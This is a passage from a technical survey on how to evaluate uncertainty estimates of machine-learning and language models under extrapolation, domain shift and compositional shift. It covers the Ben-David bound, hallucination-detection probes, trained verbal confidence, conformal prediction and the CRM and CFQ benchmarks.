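Under extrapolation, the method abstained on 98% of inputs, which is reasonable where the source data provide no information. It still answered about 3% of the concrete cases, roughly eight per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value. The classifier that supplied the weights had to estimate a ratio with no finite value, and for a few inputs its estimate was small enough for the method to give a finite interval. A finite interval is therefore not evidence that an input lies within the support of the source data.

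Source data also did not help in choosing a model for extrapolation. Across 280 comparisons, the gains from tuning on source validation data predicted gains on random splits (a rank correlation of 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04). The kernel is the function that controls how quickly a Gaussian process's uncertainty grows away from its data. Changing the kernel cut the coverage of the conformal version from 100% to 54% on the naval dataset and raised it from 25% to 72% on the heating dataset.

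## What does domain shift change, and how should uncertainty be tested under it?

Splitting one labelled pool by x alone keeps p(y|x) the same on both sides, but p(y|x) may differ in data from a new hospital, topic or website. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) define a domain d as a joint distribution p_d(x,y). A domain shift is then any move from a source domain to a target domain with a different joint distribution.

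This definition allows p(x), p(y|x) or both to change. For example, two hospitals may differ in their patients' ages, which changes p(x), and in how their doctors label borderline scans, which changes p(y|x). Calderon and colleagues also note that language researchers have no agreed definition of "domain" and use it for differences in topic, style, genre and medium.

### A word that changes its meaning

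Suppose that 80% of film reviews containing the word "unpredictable" are positive, but only 20% of car reviews containing it are. A classifier that has learned the film-review rate exactly will label every review containing the word positive with a confidence of 0.8. Its confidence is calibrated on these film reviews, but it is right about only 20% of the car reviews, so its confidence there is 60 percentage points too high.

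Importance weighting cannot correct this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the word is the whole input. Every film review with this input then gets the same weight w, so the weighted accuracy is 0.8w/w = 0.8, whatever w is. The film labels give no information about the 20% figure, which has to come from labelled car reviews or from someone who knows about cars.

Even labelled car reviews help only partly if they are used only to adjust the confidence score. Suppose "excellent" marks a positive review 80% of the time in both domains, and the two words are equally common in car reviews. Predictions based on either word get a confidence of 0.8, but only half of them are right. Changing 0.8 to 0.5 brings the calibration error on car reviews to zero, even though predictions based on "excellent" are right 80% of the time and those based on the other word 20%.

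Domain shift can also break the ranking of answers by confidence. In a set of reviews where half contain "unpredictable" and half contain "boring", suppose the reviews with "boring" are negative 60% of the time in both domains. The classifier's confidence is 0.8 for "unpredictable" and 0.6 for "boring". Its failure AUROC is 0.62 on films but 0.29 on cars, where wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. A user who trusts the most confident answers about cars therefore does worse than one who picks answers at random.

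### What the Ben-David bound leaves out

The best-known theoretical result on domain shift is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 for classifiers with two classes. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of classifier h on the source and the target, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

The divergence d(S,T) compares the inputs of the two domains. Take any two classifiers from the family under consideration and measure how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½ d(S,T). Estimating it takes no labels. The last term is

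λ = min over h′ of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

which is the combined error of the single classifier that does best on both domains together.

The proof compares h with that best classifier, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most ½ d(S,T). On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Adding these up gives the bound.

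In practice, people can measure the first two terms but usually have to assume that λ is small. That assumption fails in the review example. If every input is the word "unpredictable", the inputs are identical in both domains and d(S,T) is zero. Always answering "positive" gives errors of 0.2 on films and 0.8 on cars, and always answering "negative" gives the reverse. The errors sum to 1 either way, so λ is 1. The bound then allows a target error of up to 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Only λ reflects the change in p(y|x), and computing it requires target labels.

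λ is not a clean measure of that change either. If the word marked a positive review 80% of the time in both domains, there would be no shift at all, but λ would still be 0.4, because even the best classifier is wrong on a fifth of each.

The two terms can also trade off against each other. Suppose the input also reveals whether the review is about a film or a car. A classifier can then answer "positive" for films and "negative" for cars, which lowers λ to 0.4, but the two domains are now so easy to tell apart that ½ d(S,T) rises to 1. A training method that makes the domains look alike inside the model lowers the divergence again, but it does so by discarding the information needed to determine which meaning applies. The bound also covers only error rates, so a model whose error is well within the bound could still report useless confidence scores.

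### Setting up the test

Since theory can't rule out a change in p(y|x), testers need labelled data from domains that were not used to fit the model or its confidence score. The standard design is leave-one-domain-out testing. With data from six hospitals, for example, the tester uses five to fit the model and choose the temperature, the layer or features, and any other setting, then tests on the sixth, and repeats this with each hospital in turn. A random split of the pooled data would put all six hospitals in both parts, so it would measure uncertainty on new data from familiar hospitals rather than on data from a new hospital.

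Under domain shift, the unit of sampling is the domain rather than the item. 10,000 scans from one hospital cover only one domain, and more scans from that hospital would reveal little about performance at another. Testers should therefore compute confidence intervals from the variation between domains. They should also report the spread across domains and the result for the worst one, because each user works in a particular domain, and an average doesn't show where the uncertainty score fails.

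A drop in performance under domain shift can be measured against two baselines. Calderon and colleagues define the source drop as the model's performance on the source minus its performance on the target, and the target drop as the performance on the target of a model trained there minus that of the transferred model. In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 there, so the target drop is only 5 points, although the source drop is 15. A model trained on C would score only 70 there, so the model from A does better on C than C's own model, and its 15-point source drop reflects a harder domain. Across more than 14,000 shifts, tested with language models that are now outdated, they found that a harder target domain often explained a large source drop. The same two comparisons can be made with AUROC or calibration error.

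With target labels, testers can also separate the change in inputs from the change in p(y|x). In the earlier example, "unpredictable" and "boring" are equally common in film reviews. Suppose that 90% of the car reviews contain "unpredictable".

| | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Films, reweighted to the car mix | 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Cars | 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.6 | 0.24 |

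The new mix of inputs alone would have raised accuracy by 8 points, but the change in p(y|x) lowered it by 54. Reporting only the net drop of 46 points would have hidden the fact that the two effects have opposite signs. They can be separated this way only for inputs that occur in both domains. If the target includes inputs outside the source support, the part of the accuracy change not explained by the input mix combines the effects of a change in p(y|x) and of extrapolation.

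In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang used part of this design in an early experiment on confidence. They took a question-answering model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and other question sets. They trained a second model, the calibrator, on SQuAD and one additional dataset to predict whether an answer was right, then tested it on a third dataset. At a required accuracy of 80%, the system could answer 56% of the questions using the calibrator, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities. The language model is long out of date, but the experiment kept the test domain out of the calibrator's training, which some later studies failed to do.

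### Detectors that read a model's activations

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false, or that the documents given to the model do not support. Many researchers try to detect hallucinations from a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from answers labelled right or wrong. Developers can label only a limited amount of data, so a probe is much more useful if it works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Studies published since September 2025 disagree about whether probes work on such questions.

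Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, first used RAGTruth, a dataset of answers to questions, summaries, and texts written from structured data, all of which must stick to material in the prompt. People had marked 86% of Llama 2 7B's texts from structured data as containing hallucinations, but only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every text from structured data and nothing else therefore gets an AUROC of 0.71. A leading detector, ReDeEP, got 0.73 to 0.75. Within the three tasks, its token-level version scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58, so most of its apparent skill came from telling the tasks apart. This is easy to do from activations, since the structured data are in a distinctive format (JSON), and a linear probe recognised that task without error.

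They then applied five detectors fitted or tuned on RAGTruth to SQuAD, and AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Transfer between the three RAGTruth tasks was nearly as poor, but the shift may not explain all of the low scores on new tasks. In that comparison, a logistic regression probe averaged only 0.58 on the task it had trained on and 0.52 on the other two. The drop is small because the probe was already close to the chance level of 0.5 on its own task.

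Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers were enough to predict whether it would hallucinate. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether such neurons still predict hallucination in a different domain. They scored each neuron by its activation times the size of its output weights, and fitted a logistic regression to the scores with a penalty that leaves most neurons out. Across five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code), AUROC averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 on a different one.

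The reported 95% interval for the second figure is 0.545 to 0.581. The 150 results behind it come from five models on each of 30 ordered pairs of domains, but those pairs are made from only six domains. Averaging the results for each target domain first gives six numbers between 0.51 and 0.60, and an interval of about 0.53 to 0.60. This interval is nearly twice as wide, and still somewhat too narrow, because the same six domains also supply the training data. The main finding still holds, since even 0.60 is far below 0.78.

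The source drop and the target drop can differ for the same pair of domains. A detector trained on general knowledge scores 0.861 on general knowledge and 0.510 on code, a source drop of 0.35. But a detector trained on code scores only 0.585 on code, so the target drop is 0.08, and most of the apparent failure to transfer is due to errors on code being hard to detect this way. From code to general knowledge, the target drop is 0.39, the largest of all the pairs.

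Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave models true and false answers supplied by the datasets, averaged the activations for each kind, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. But the directions for different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). With 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, a probe reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for one trained on that full dataset.

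Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, report the opposite. Their detector uses the activations of one middle layer, either for the question alone or for the question and the answer. They trained it on each of four question sets and tested it on the other three. For most pairs of training and test sets, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.88 with the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. They conclude that developers can use one detector on varied questions without retraining it.

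### Why some detectors transfer and others don't

Two more recent papers also found good transfer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests sparse neuron probes on one model, Gemma 3 4B, with three sets of questions. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate "observer" model that reads the finished answer, so the detector does not need access to the model that wrote it. The table compares the results.

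| Study | Trained on → tested on | AUROC on the same kind of data | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth → SQuAD | 0.70–0.80 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | One of six tasks → another | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Lee and colleagues | Supplied answers → the model's own answers | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues (question only) | One question set → another | 0.82–0.87 | 0.72–0.88 (most pairs) |
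| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | General-knowledge questions → biomedical questions, search queries | 0.81 | 0.87, 0.72 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth → HaluEval question answering | not comparable | 0.84–0.94 |

The datasets differ in more than topic. All four of Bhatnagar and colleagues' datasets ask a model to answer factual questions from memory, and GPT-4o judged every answer using the same instructions. Three contain open questions on general knowledge, and the fourth is multiple choice. Vaddi and Vaddi's six "domains" are six different tasks, which include classifying the sentiment of a financial sentence, judging right and wrong, and deciding whether a program has a security flaw. Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong classification as a hallucination, which stretches the word, because a model can misjudge the tone of a financial headline without inventing anything.

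The best evidence that the task matters more than the topic comes from comparing the two neuron studies, which use the same kind of probe. All three datasets in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* consist of questions to answer. A probe trained on general knowledge scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, despite the large change of topic. It scored 0.721 on search queries, slightly better than a probe trained on search queries (0.702).

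Vaddi and Vaddi's one notable exception fits this too. Detectors transferred fairly well between law and science, at 0.70 and 0.72 on average and up to 0.87 for one model. They suggest this is because both subjects involve structured logical reasoning. But both datasets are also multiple choice with several written options, unlike the other four, so the experiment can't show whether the shared reasoning or the shared format explains the transfer.

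A similar doubt applies to Vaddi and Vaddi's below-chance results, such as an AUROC of 0.21 for one model when a detector was moved from code to moral judgement. They take this as evidence that neurons that signal errors in one domain signal correct answers in another. But as the review example shows, any feature whose relation to correctness reverses will have this effect, even a superficial one. Both tasks have two possible answers, so if a model answers "yes" too often in one and "no" too often in the other, a probe that tracks which answer the model gave will rank the errors backwards. Some of the test sets are also very small. With 26 questions, half answered wrongly, an uninformative detector could score anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.73 by chance.

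In the same study, switching off the selected "hallucination neurons" changed the rate of wrong answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is another reason to be cautious about them, because they seem to accompany errors without causing them, and such a correlation may well not carry over to a new task.

Lee and colleagues' small pilot isolates the effect of where answers come from better than any of the larger comparisons. It kept the model and the questions the same (817 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions) and varied only whether the answers were supplied or written by the model. A probe scored 0.943 on supplied answers, but the direction it relied on scored 0.477, no better than chance, on the model's own answers. Reading a false answer and producing one are evidently different situations for a probe, so results on supplied answers shouldn't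 be taken as evidence about generated ones.

This also weakens the evidence from the near-perpendicular directions. Lee and colleagues argue that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction. In support, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found a cosine similarity of 0.85 between the directions for the two halves. But the halves share a format and a style of true and false answers as well as a type of hallucination, so a probe that had learned only the dataset's quirks would give the same result. A better test would compare the directions for the same type of hallucination in two independently built datasets.

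Training on a mix of tasks with unequal error rates, as in RAGTruth, rewards a detector for recognising the task. Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained on all four of their datasets together and found strong results on each. They take this as a sign that the features do not depend on the dataset, but the training data included the target dataset, so this does not test performance on a new domain. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) does test this, by training on two datasets and testing on a third. Neither a linear probe nor a more elaborate one transferred reliably, and the paper points to differences in answer format and type of error. Training on two domains therefore does not guarantee transfer to a third.

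Layer choice probably explains less. Bhatnagar and colleagues fixed layer 19 for all their transfer tests, because tuning the layer on the target would have given the detector information about it. This was the right decision, although they had also seen performance on one of the four datasets peak around layer 20. Dubanowska and colleagues used the layers and settings that worked best on RAGTruth as a whole. This avoids tuning on the target, but a detector can raise its score on RAGTruth as a whole by recognising the task, so they may have picked the layers where the shortcut was strongest. Vaddi and Vaddi used neurons from all layers and still saw transfer fail, so a fixed middle layer can't be the whole explanation.

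The amount of training data may matter more. Bhatnagar and colleagues had about 31,000 labelled answers for their largest dataset, while Vaddi and Vaddi had 1,000 questions per domain and hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from (about 459,000 in the largest model). When Vaddi and Vaddi refitted a detector with a different random seed, fewer than half of the neurons chosen in either run were chosen in both.

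*Grounding Probes* is the hardest result to reconcile with the others, because it uses RAGTruth as its source dataset, as Dubanowska and colleagues did, yet transfers well. Its target dataset, HaluEval, also tests whether a given text supports an answer, so the task stays much the same. A language model was told to write HaluEval's false answers, which may make them easier to detect than errors a model makes without being told to. Although the ranking remained good on HaluEval, the default decision threshold was further off than on RAGTruth.

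These probes seem to transfer across topics when the task, the answer format and the source of the answers stay the same, and to fail when those change. Of the studies here, only the pilot on supplied answers varied one of these factors at a time. Asking the same questions in open and multiple-choice form, on several topics, would be a fairly easy way to isolate the effect of answer format.

### Confidence that the model states itself

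A language model can also state its confidence as a number, which requires no access to its activations. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to do this twice per question, before and after reasoning. The model gives the first number before it has produced an answer, so the target is the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. The target for the second number is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for each number falls as its squared distance from the target grows.

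All training used mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues also used a mathematics set to choose which version of each model to test. They then tested that version, unchanged, on GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which ask for facts. The table shows results for the second number. The "Answer reward only" model was rewarded for correct answers but not for calibration. The last column, computed from the accuracies, gives the Brier score a model would get if its confidence always equaled its accuracy on that dataset.

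| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE, answer reward only | ECE, CALIBER | Failure AUROC, CALIBER | Brier, CALIBER | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.780 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.382 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.630 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.050 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
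| 30B, mathematics | 0.817 | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.570 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Training on mathematics clearly improved calibration on all three new domains. CALIBER also had a lower ECE than every method with a single confidence estimate, except on SimpleQA with the larger model. Calibration was still poor on SimpleQA, the worst domain, where both models answered about 5% of questions correctly and the calibration error was 30 points for the smaller model and 40 for the larger. The larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one on mathematics but worse on average over the new domains, so calibration on the training domain did not predict which of the two would be better calibrated under shift.

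The constant in the last column is useful only as a baseline for the individual confidence scores, because setting it requires knowing the accuracy on the new domain, which takes labels. The scores beat the constant easily on TriviaQA. On GPQA, the smaller model's scores did slightly worse than the constant, even though their ECE of 0.093 was the lowest of any method for that model.

Finlay and colleagues also ran a version with the two targets swapped. For the smaller model, the swapped version had a lower ECE than CALIBER on mathematics, 0.024 against 0.028. On GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.123, 0.128 and 0.529, clearly worse than CALIBER's each time. Choosing between the two by ECE on mathematics alone would therefore have selected the version that was worse on the other three datasets.

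### Prediction sets for a new domain

Weighted conformal prediction produces useless prediction sets when the test input gets a very large weight. This happens easily with text, because a classifier can usually tell two subjects apart. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the method to avoid this problem in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*.

They first turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers with a sentence-embedding model, which places prompts of similar meaning close together. They then use a source-versus-target classifier, as in ordinary importance weighting, to estimate the weights w_i of the labelled source examples. The new step is to replace the test input's own weight by the largest weight among the source examples, w_max. The share of the total weight that goes to an infinite error score is then

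w_max / (Σ_i w_i + w_max)

This share is the same for every test input, so one threshold applies to the whole target domain. If the share exceeds 10%, a set meant to contain the truth 90% of the time has to include every possible answer. Lin and colleagues show that the share lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size of the weighted source examples. The share therefore always exceeds 10% when n_eff is below 9, which makes the sets useless, and never does when n_eff is above 81.

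With w_max as the replacement weight, they prove that the sets contain the correct answer with probability at least

1 − α − Σ_i E[π_i · TV_i]

Here 1 − α is the desired coverage and π_i is example i's share of the weight. TV_i measures how much the joint distribution of all the error scores would change if the scores of example i and the test input were swapped. It is 0 if the two scores are interchangeable and 1 if the swap gives a completely different distribution. The last term is a penalty for the difference between the domains, and estimating it would require target labels.

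The review example shows how large the penalty can be. Suppose a user wants sets that contain the right label 75% of the time, and every review is the single word "unpredictable". The error score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label, so it is 0.2 for a positive review and 0.8 for a negative one. On films, 80% of the scores are 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2 and every set is {positive}. The inputs are the same in both domains, so all the weights are 1 and the new method reduces to the ordinary one. On cars, the sets contain the right label only 20% of the time. The penalty is 0.6, so the theorem guarantees coverage of only about 0.15. This guarantee is correct, but a user with no car labels would see only the 75% target.

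Lin and colleagues tested the method on six-option multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 open language models, mostly from the time of Llama 2. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. The new method raised the median coverage for every model and made severe shortfalls rarer, but its prediction sets were moderately larger.

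They also asked whether the method had adapted to the shift or merely enlarged all the sets. Coverage rose most where the ordinary method had failed worst and hardly changed where that method had been adequate. They regard this as strong evidence of adaptation. However, a uniform increase in the threshold could produce much the same pattern, because a pair that already has 98% coverage has little room to improve. A more convincing control would enlarge the ordinary sets to the same average size and then compare the two methods' coverage.

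The 272 pairs also come from only 17 subjects, all in one benchmark and one answer format. Given what happened to the hallucination detectors when the format changed, good results across these subjects are limited evidence for other kinds of domain shift. The method needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the target domain before it can answer any of them. Lin and colleagues have not yet extended it to free-form answers or compared it with other conformal methods designed for shifted data.

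## What does compositional shift change, and how should uncertainty be tested under it?

Under compositional shift, every part of a test item occurred in training, but some test items combine the parts in new ways. For example, a model may be trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Data from a new hospital or website, by contrast, can contain things that never occurred in training. One common formal definition of compositional shift applies to items with attributes, such as an object's colour and shape, and another applies to items built by rules, such as sentences and database queries.

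### A missing combination of attributes

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes each input x by a list of attributes z = (z_1, …, z_m). Its running example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures with two attributes, bird type and background. The training data include three of the four combinations.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | seen | missing |
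| Landbird | seen | seen |

One definition of compositional shift has two conditions. First, the distribution of inputs for a given combination of attribute values, p(x|z), is the same in training and testing. Second, the test data include at least one combination that has zero probability in training, although each of its attribute values occurs there in some other combination. Studies of robustness more often use data in which every combination occurs but some are rare, so developers can give the rare ones more weight. Weighting doesn't help under compositional shift, because the training data contain no examples of the missing combination, such as waterbirds on land.

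A simplified example from the same paper shows how this affects confidence. Each input has two features, and each group follows a normal distribution with variance 1 around its centre. Suppose the first feature is centred on −1 for waterbirds and +1 for landbirds, and the second on −1 for land and +1 for water. At the input (−1, −2), the first feature is typical of a waterbird and the second is more land-like than a typical land background. The second column below gives each group's density at this input, up to a common factor.

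| Group | Density at (−1, −2) | Probability given the three training groups | Probability given four equally common groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.011 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Landbird on land | 0.082 | 0.867 | 0.117 |
| Landbird on water | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.607 | 0 | 0.865 |

A classifier that has learned the training distribution perfectly will predict "landbird" with a confidence of 0.88, but in the test data that prediction is right only 12% of the time. The classifier is calibrated on the training distribution, so collecting more data from that distribution or recalibrating on it would not reveal the problem.

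### How compositional risk minimization fills the gap

To say anything about the missing group, Mahajan and colleagues have to assume something about how attributes combine. They assume an additive energy model:

p(x|z) = exp(−Σ_i E_i(x, z_i)) / Z(z)

Each attribute value contributes its own energy term E_i, which is low when the input fits that value. Z(z) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each combination add up to 1. Because no term depends on two attributes at once, the terms for "waterbird" and "land" can be recovered from the groups that do occur:

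p(x | waterbird, land) ∝ p(x | waterbird, water) · p(x | landbird, land) / p(x | landbird, water)

For the input above, this gives 0.0111 · 0.0821 / 0.0015, or about 0.61, which matches the density in the table. The assumption would fail if a combination had features that neither attribute has alone. Suppose waterbirds swim in the water pictures but stand with their legs visible in the land pictures, while landbirds perch the same way in both. The three seen groups would then contain no information about a waterbird's legs.

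Compositional risk minimization (CRM) uses this model without estimating p(x|z) itself, which is hard for images. It trains a classifier that gives each seen combination the score

−Σ_i E_i(x, z_i) + log p_tr(z) − B(z)

and converts the scores to probabilities. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct combination and learns both the energies and the offsets B(z), which stand in for log Z(z).

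The classifier then needs adjusting for the test data. CRM replaces log p_tr(z) with log p_te(z), treating all combinations as equally common if nothing better is known. It also needs an offset for the missing combination, which training could not supply, so it computes new offsets from the training inputs:

B\*(z) = log of the mean over training inputs x of [ exp(−Σ_i E_i(x, z_i)) / D(x) ]

Here D(x) is the sum of exp(score) over the seen combinations. If the model is correct, D(x) is proportional to p_tr(x), so the mean is an importance-weighted estimate of Z(z). As usual with importance weighting, if few training inputs look like a waterbird on land, those few will determine the result. To predict only the type of bird, CRM adds up the probabilities over the backgrounds.

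Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the exact test probabilities under four conditions: the additive model holds, the classifier has learned the training distribution perfectly, the assumed p_te(z) is correct, and every test combination lies in the "discrete affine hull" of the training combinations. Each combination can be written as a list of zeros and ones that marks its attribute values. A combination is in the hull if its list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. For the missing cell in Waterbirds, the weights are +1, +1 and −1, as in the formula above.

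Three of the four cells are therefore enough, but two opposite cells are not. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, the bird and the background always change together, so we can't tell from the data which one is responsible for a difference between pictures. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that no method can extrapolate beyond the hull using only the additive assumption.

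The hull grows quickly as combinations are added. With m attributes of d values each, there are d^m combinations. If d is large enough, the hull of a random draw of 2c(md + d log d) combinations contains all d^m with probability above 1 − 1/c. For five attributes with ten values each and c = 10, that is about 1,460 draws from 100,000 combinations.

The condition on p_te(z) is the most likely to cause calibration problems. Suppose only 5% of test pictures show waterbirds on land and the other three groups are equally common. At the input (−1, −2), the true probability of a waterbird is then 0.56, but CRM with equal group frequencies would give 0.88. Both probabilities lead to the prediction "waterbird", so accuracy on such inputs would not reveal the error.

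Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of existing datasets and left the test data unchanged. NICO++ already lacked some groups in training, so they removed those groups only from its validation data. The table shows accuracy (%) on the worst group, averaged over the choice of removed group. The third column gives the best result from three methods that, like CRM, use the group labels.

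| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of three other methods | CRM | Ordinary training, no group removed | CRM, no group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 62.3 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0 | 67.8 | 81.8 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 60.5 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 63.0 | 74.7 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 68.0 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 61.0 | 70.0 |
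| NICO++ (photographs) | 35.3 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 39.0 |

CRM did best on all six, though its lead on NICO++ is within the noise. When Mahajan and colleagues replaced the computed offsets with those from training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 78.7% to 55.7%. The last two columns help separate the effect of a missing combination from that of a hard one. On Waterbirds, ordinary training got only 62.3% on its worst group even with all four groups present, so the missing group accounts for only part of its shortfall, about 19 points.

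Average accuracy hides most of the drop on the worst group. On Waterbirds, ordinary training averaged 77.9% accuracy but got 43.0% on the worst group. In theory, CRM gives correct probabilities, but the experiments report only accuracy, so they don't test whether its probabilities are calibrated on the missing group.

### New combinations of familiar rules

A sentence has no fixed list of attributes, so the second definition uses the rules that build the sentence. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, call each rule an atom and each way of combining rules in an example a compound. In the questions about films, "direct", "produce" and the pattern "Who [verb] [film]?" are atoms, and "Who directed [film]?" is a compound. A good test of compositional generalisation keeps atom frequencies nearly the same in training and testing and makes compound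 frequencies as different as possible.

They measure both with the Chernoff coefficient, which compares two distributions. If item k has probability p_k in training and q_k in testing, then

C_α = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

atom divergence D_A = 1 − C_0.5, computed over atoms

compound divergence D_C = 1 − C_0.1, computed over compounds

Both divergences are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The small exponent of 0.1 makes D_C depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training and much less on how often.

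Suppose each question combines one of two patterns ("Who…" or "Did…") with one of two verbs ("direct" or "produce"). In the test set, "Who direct" and "Did produce" each make up 5% of the questions, while "Who produce" and "Did direct" each make up 45%. One training set reverses these shares, with 45% each for the first two combinations and 5% each for the other two. Another training set contains only "Who direct" and "Did produce", at 50% each. In all three sets, each pattern appears in half the questions, and so does each verb, so D_A between either training set and the test set is 0.

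| Training set | D_C (α = 0.1) | Same calculation with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All four compounds, shares reversed | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Two compounds missing | 0.87 | 0.68 |

With the exponent at 0.1, a ninefold change in compound frequency has little effect on the divergence, but removing the compounds entirely raises it almost to its maximum. In real data, compounds overlap because a long phrase contains many shorter ones. Keysers and colleagues therefore give less weight to a compound that nearly always appears inside the same larger one.

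The method also works outside language. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies it to videos labelled with 97 verbs and 300 nouns, and achieves an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6.

### Template, length and maximum-compound-divergence splits

Most tests of this kind use semantic parsing, in which a model turns a sentence into a program. SCAN is a small artificial dataset that pairs commands such as "turn left twice and jump" with lists of actions. Keysers and colleagues built a larger dataset, CFQ, which pairs 239,357 questions with database queries. It was generated with 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN.

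There are several ways to divide such data. A length split trains on short outputs and tests on long ones. A template split replaces names in the programs with placeholders and puts all examples that share the resulting program on the same side. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Oren, Herzig and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "What length is [river]?" and "How long is [river]?", which have the same program. A random split could put one in training and the other in testing, so a model could answer correctly by recalling the whole program. A maximum-compound-divergence (MCD) split is chosen to maximize compound divergence (D_C) while keeping atom divergence (D_A) at or below 0.02.

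The table shows measurements from Keysers and colleagues for CFQ. The last row gives the averages of three MCD splits. A length ratio of 1 means training and test outputs are equally long on average.

| Split | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Share of test templates seen in training | Training length / test length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Output length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
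| Output template | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| MCD | 0.020 | 0.704 | 0.05 | 0.79 |

None of CFQ's template, length and MCD splits completely isolates the effect of new combinations. The template split keeps the atoms and the average length nearly fixed, but it leaves compound divergence close to zero. Every full program is new, but the smaller combinations inside it are about as familiar as in a random split. The length split changes length most of all and shifts the atoms slightly. The MCD splits change the combinations far more than either, but their training outputs are about a fifth shorter than their test outputs.

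Three neural networks of the time, trained from scratch, got 97% to 99% of CFQ queries right on a random split and 15% to 19% on MCD splits. Across splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length explained 11% to 22%. According to Google Research's summary of the work, *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, the highest compound divergence the team could reach on CFQ was 0.7.

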